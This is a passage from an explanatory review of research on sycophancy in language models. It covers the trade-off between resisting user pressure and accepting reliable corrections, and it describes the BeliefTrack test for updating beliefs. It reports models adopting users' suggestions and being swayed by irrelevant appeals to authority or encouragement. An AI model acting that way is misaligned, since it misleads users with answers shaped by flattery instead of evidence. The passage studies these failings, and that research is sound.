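A model with a low sycophancy score may not be better at separating the user's beliefs from the evidence. In another comparison, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and the added claim supported the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Both models therefore adopted the user's suggestion about four fifths as often as the source's, and Opus 5 followed the user less than Sonnet 5 did mainly because it was less likely to adopt anyone's suggestion.

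Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. They made models less willing to accept claims from reliable sources as well as from the user, and the two reductions were strongly correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models). Shapira and colleagues then zeroed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also responded less to corrections from reliable sources. Sycophancy and acceptance of reliable corrections apparently share some of the same mechanisms.

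That machinery may still have a part that registers the user's opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) distinguishes the attention heads that carry the user's opinion from those that output the answer. These "opinion heads" work across prompt formats, but the model uses a different mechanism for pushback that contains no claim. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' findings, because the opinion heads might register anyone else's opinion too. They would count as part of a user model only if they responded differently when the same words came from another speaker.

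Shapira and colleagues tested four recent models, but did not include any from Google or the newest flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Untested models may behave differently, since Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 differed sharply even though they come from the same company and generation.

### Keeping track of evidence through a conversation

At every turn of a conversation, a model must either keep or revise its own view. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a test of this whose right answers a program can calculate exactly. In one of its two tasks, a hidden rule accepts some sets of three numbers and rejects others, and the model must list every candidate rule that fits the evidence so far.

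Suppose the candidates are "the numbers ascend", "they sum to more than 10" and "they span at most 5". The model learns that the rule rejects (3, 8, 1) and accepts (−1, 7, 8). The first result rules out the sum, which is 12, and the second rules out the span, which is 9. Only "ascend" remains. BeliefTrack then checks for three kinds of failure:

- In a *failed stay*, the model changes its list although the new evidence is redundant, such as the news that the rule accepts (4, 5, 6).
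- In a *failed update*, the model doesn't revise its list properly after a correction. If the rule in fact accepts (3, 8, 1), "ascend" is wrong and "sum to more than 10" is the only candidate left.
- In a *failed isolation*, the model gets the list right until someone adds a remark that has no bearing on the rule.

In a pilot with 135 examples that included irrelevant remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7%. Xu and colleagues studied two smaller models in more detail. On the rule task, Qwen3.5-9B had failure rates of 47.0% for staying, 60.0% for updating and 83.7% for isolation. The model gets three attempts at each example, and the example counts as a failure if any attempt fails. If the attempts were independent, an 83.7% failure rate would correspond to about 45% for each attempt.

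Appeals to authority caused the most isolation failures. Remarks that encouraged the model's current answer usually caused the second most, and time pressure or emotional appeals had a smaller effect. None of these remarks changed the evidence, so the failures are clearer cases of undue influence than many changes of answer in sycophancy tests, where a user's claim might itself be evidence. They are also evidence that a cue in the text can change a model's answer without the model estimating what the user believes.

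Telling the models to keep track of the valid evidence helped only some of the time and sometimes made them worse. Training worked much better. When Xu and colleagues rewarded each model for how closely its list matched the correct one, failure rates fell by 70.9% on average. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on the rule task, its isolation failure rate on that task fell from 83.7% to 18.6%, although the training had included no irrelevant remarks. The improvement partly carried over to the other task, finding faults in electrical circuits.

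The researchers also asked the models to rank all the candidates at various points. Sometimes an untrained model ranked a correct candidate first but left it off its list. A model's answer to one question can therefore differ from what another question would reveal, which is also why Choi and colleagues distinguished direct answers from revealed beliefs.

Xu and colleagues warn that, outside such closed tasks, a model that filters out too much might ignore a user's legitimate corrections. Their test also measures only what the model itself concludes from the evidence. Suppose Sam watches the first two results and leaves before the correction. An assistant helping him would need to keep two lists, one with "sum to more than 10" for itself and one with "ascend" for Sam. A model could score perfectly on BeliefTrack and still assume that Sam knew about the correction.
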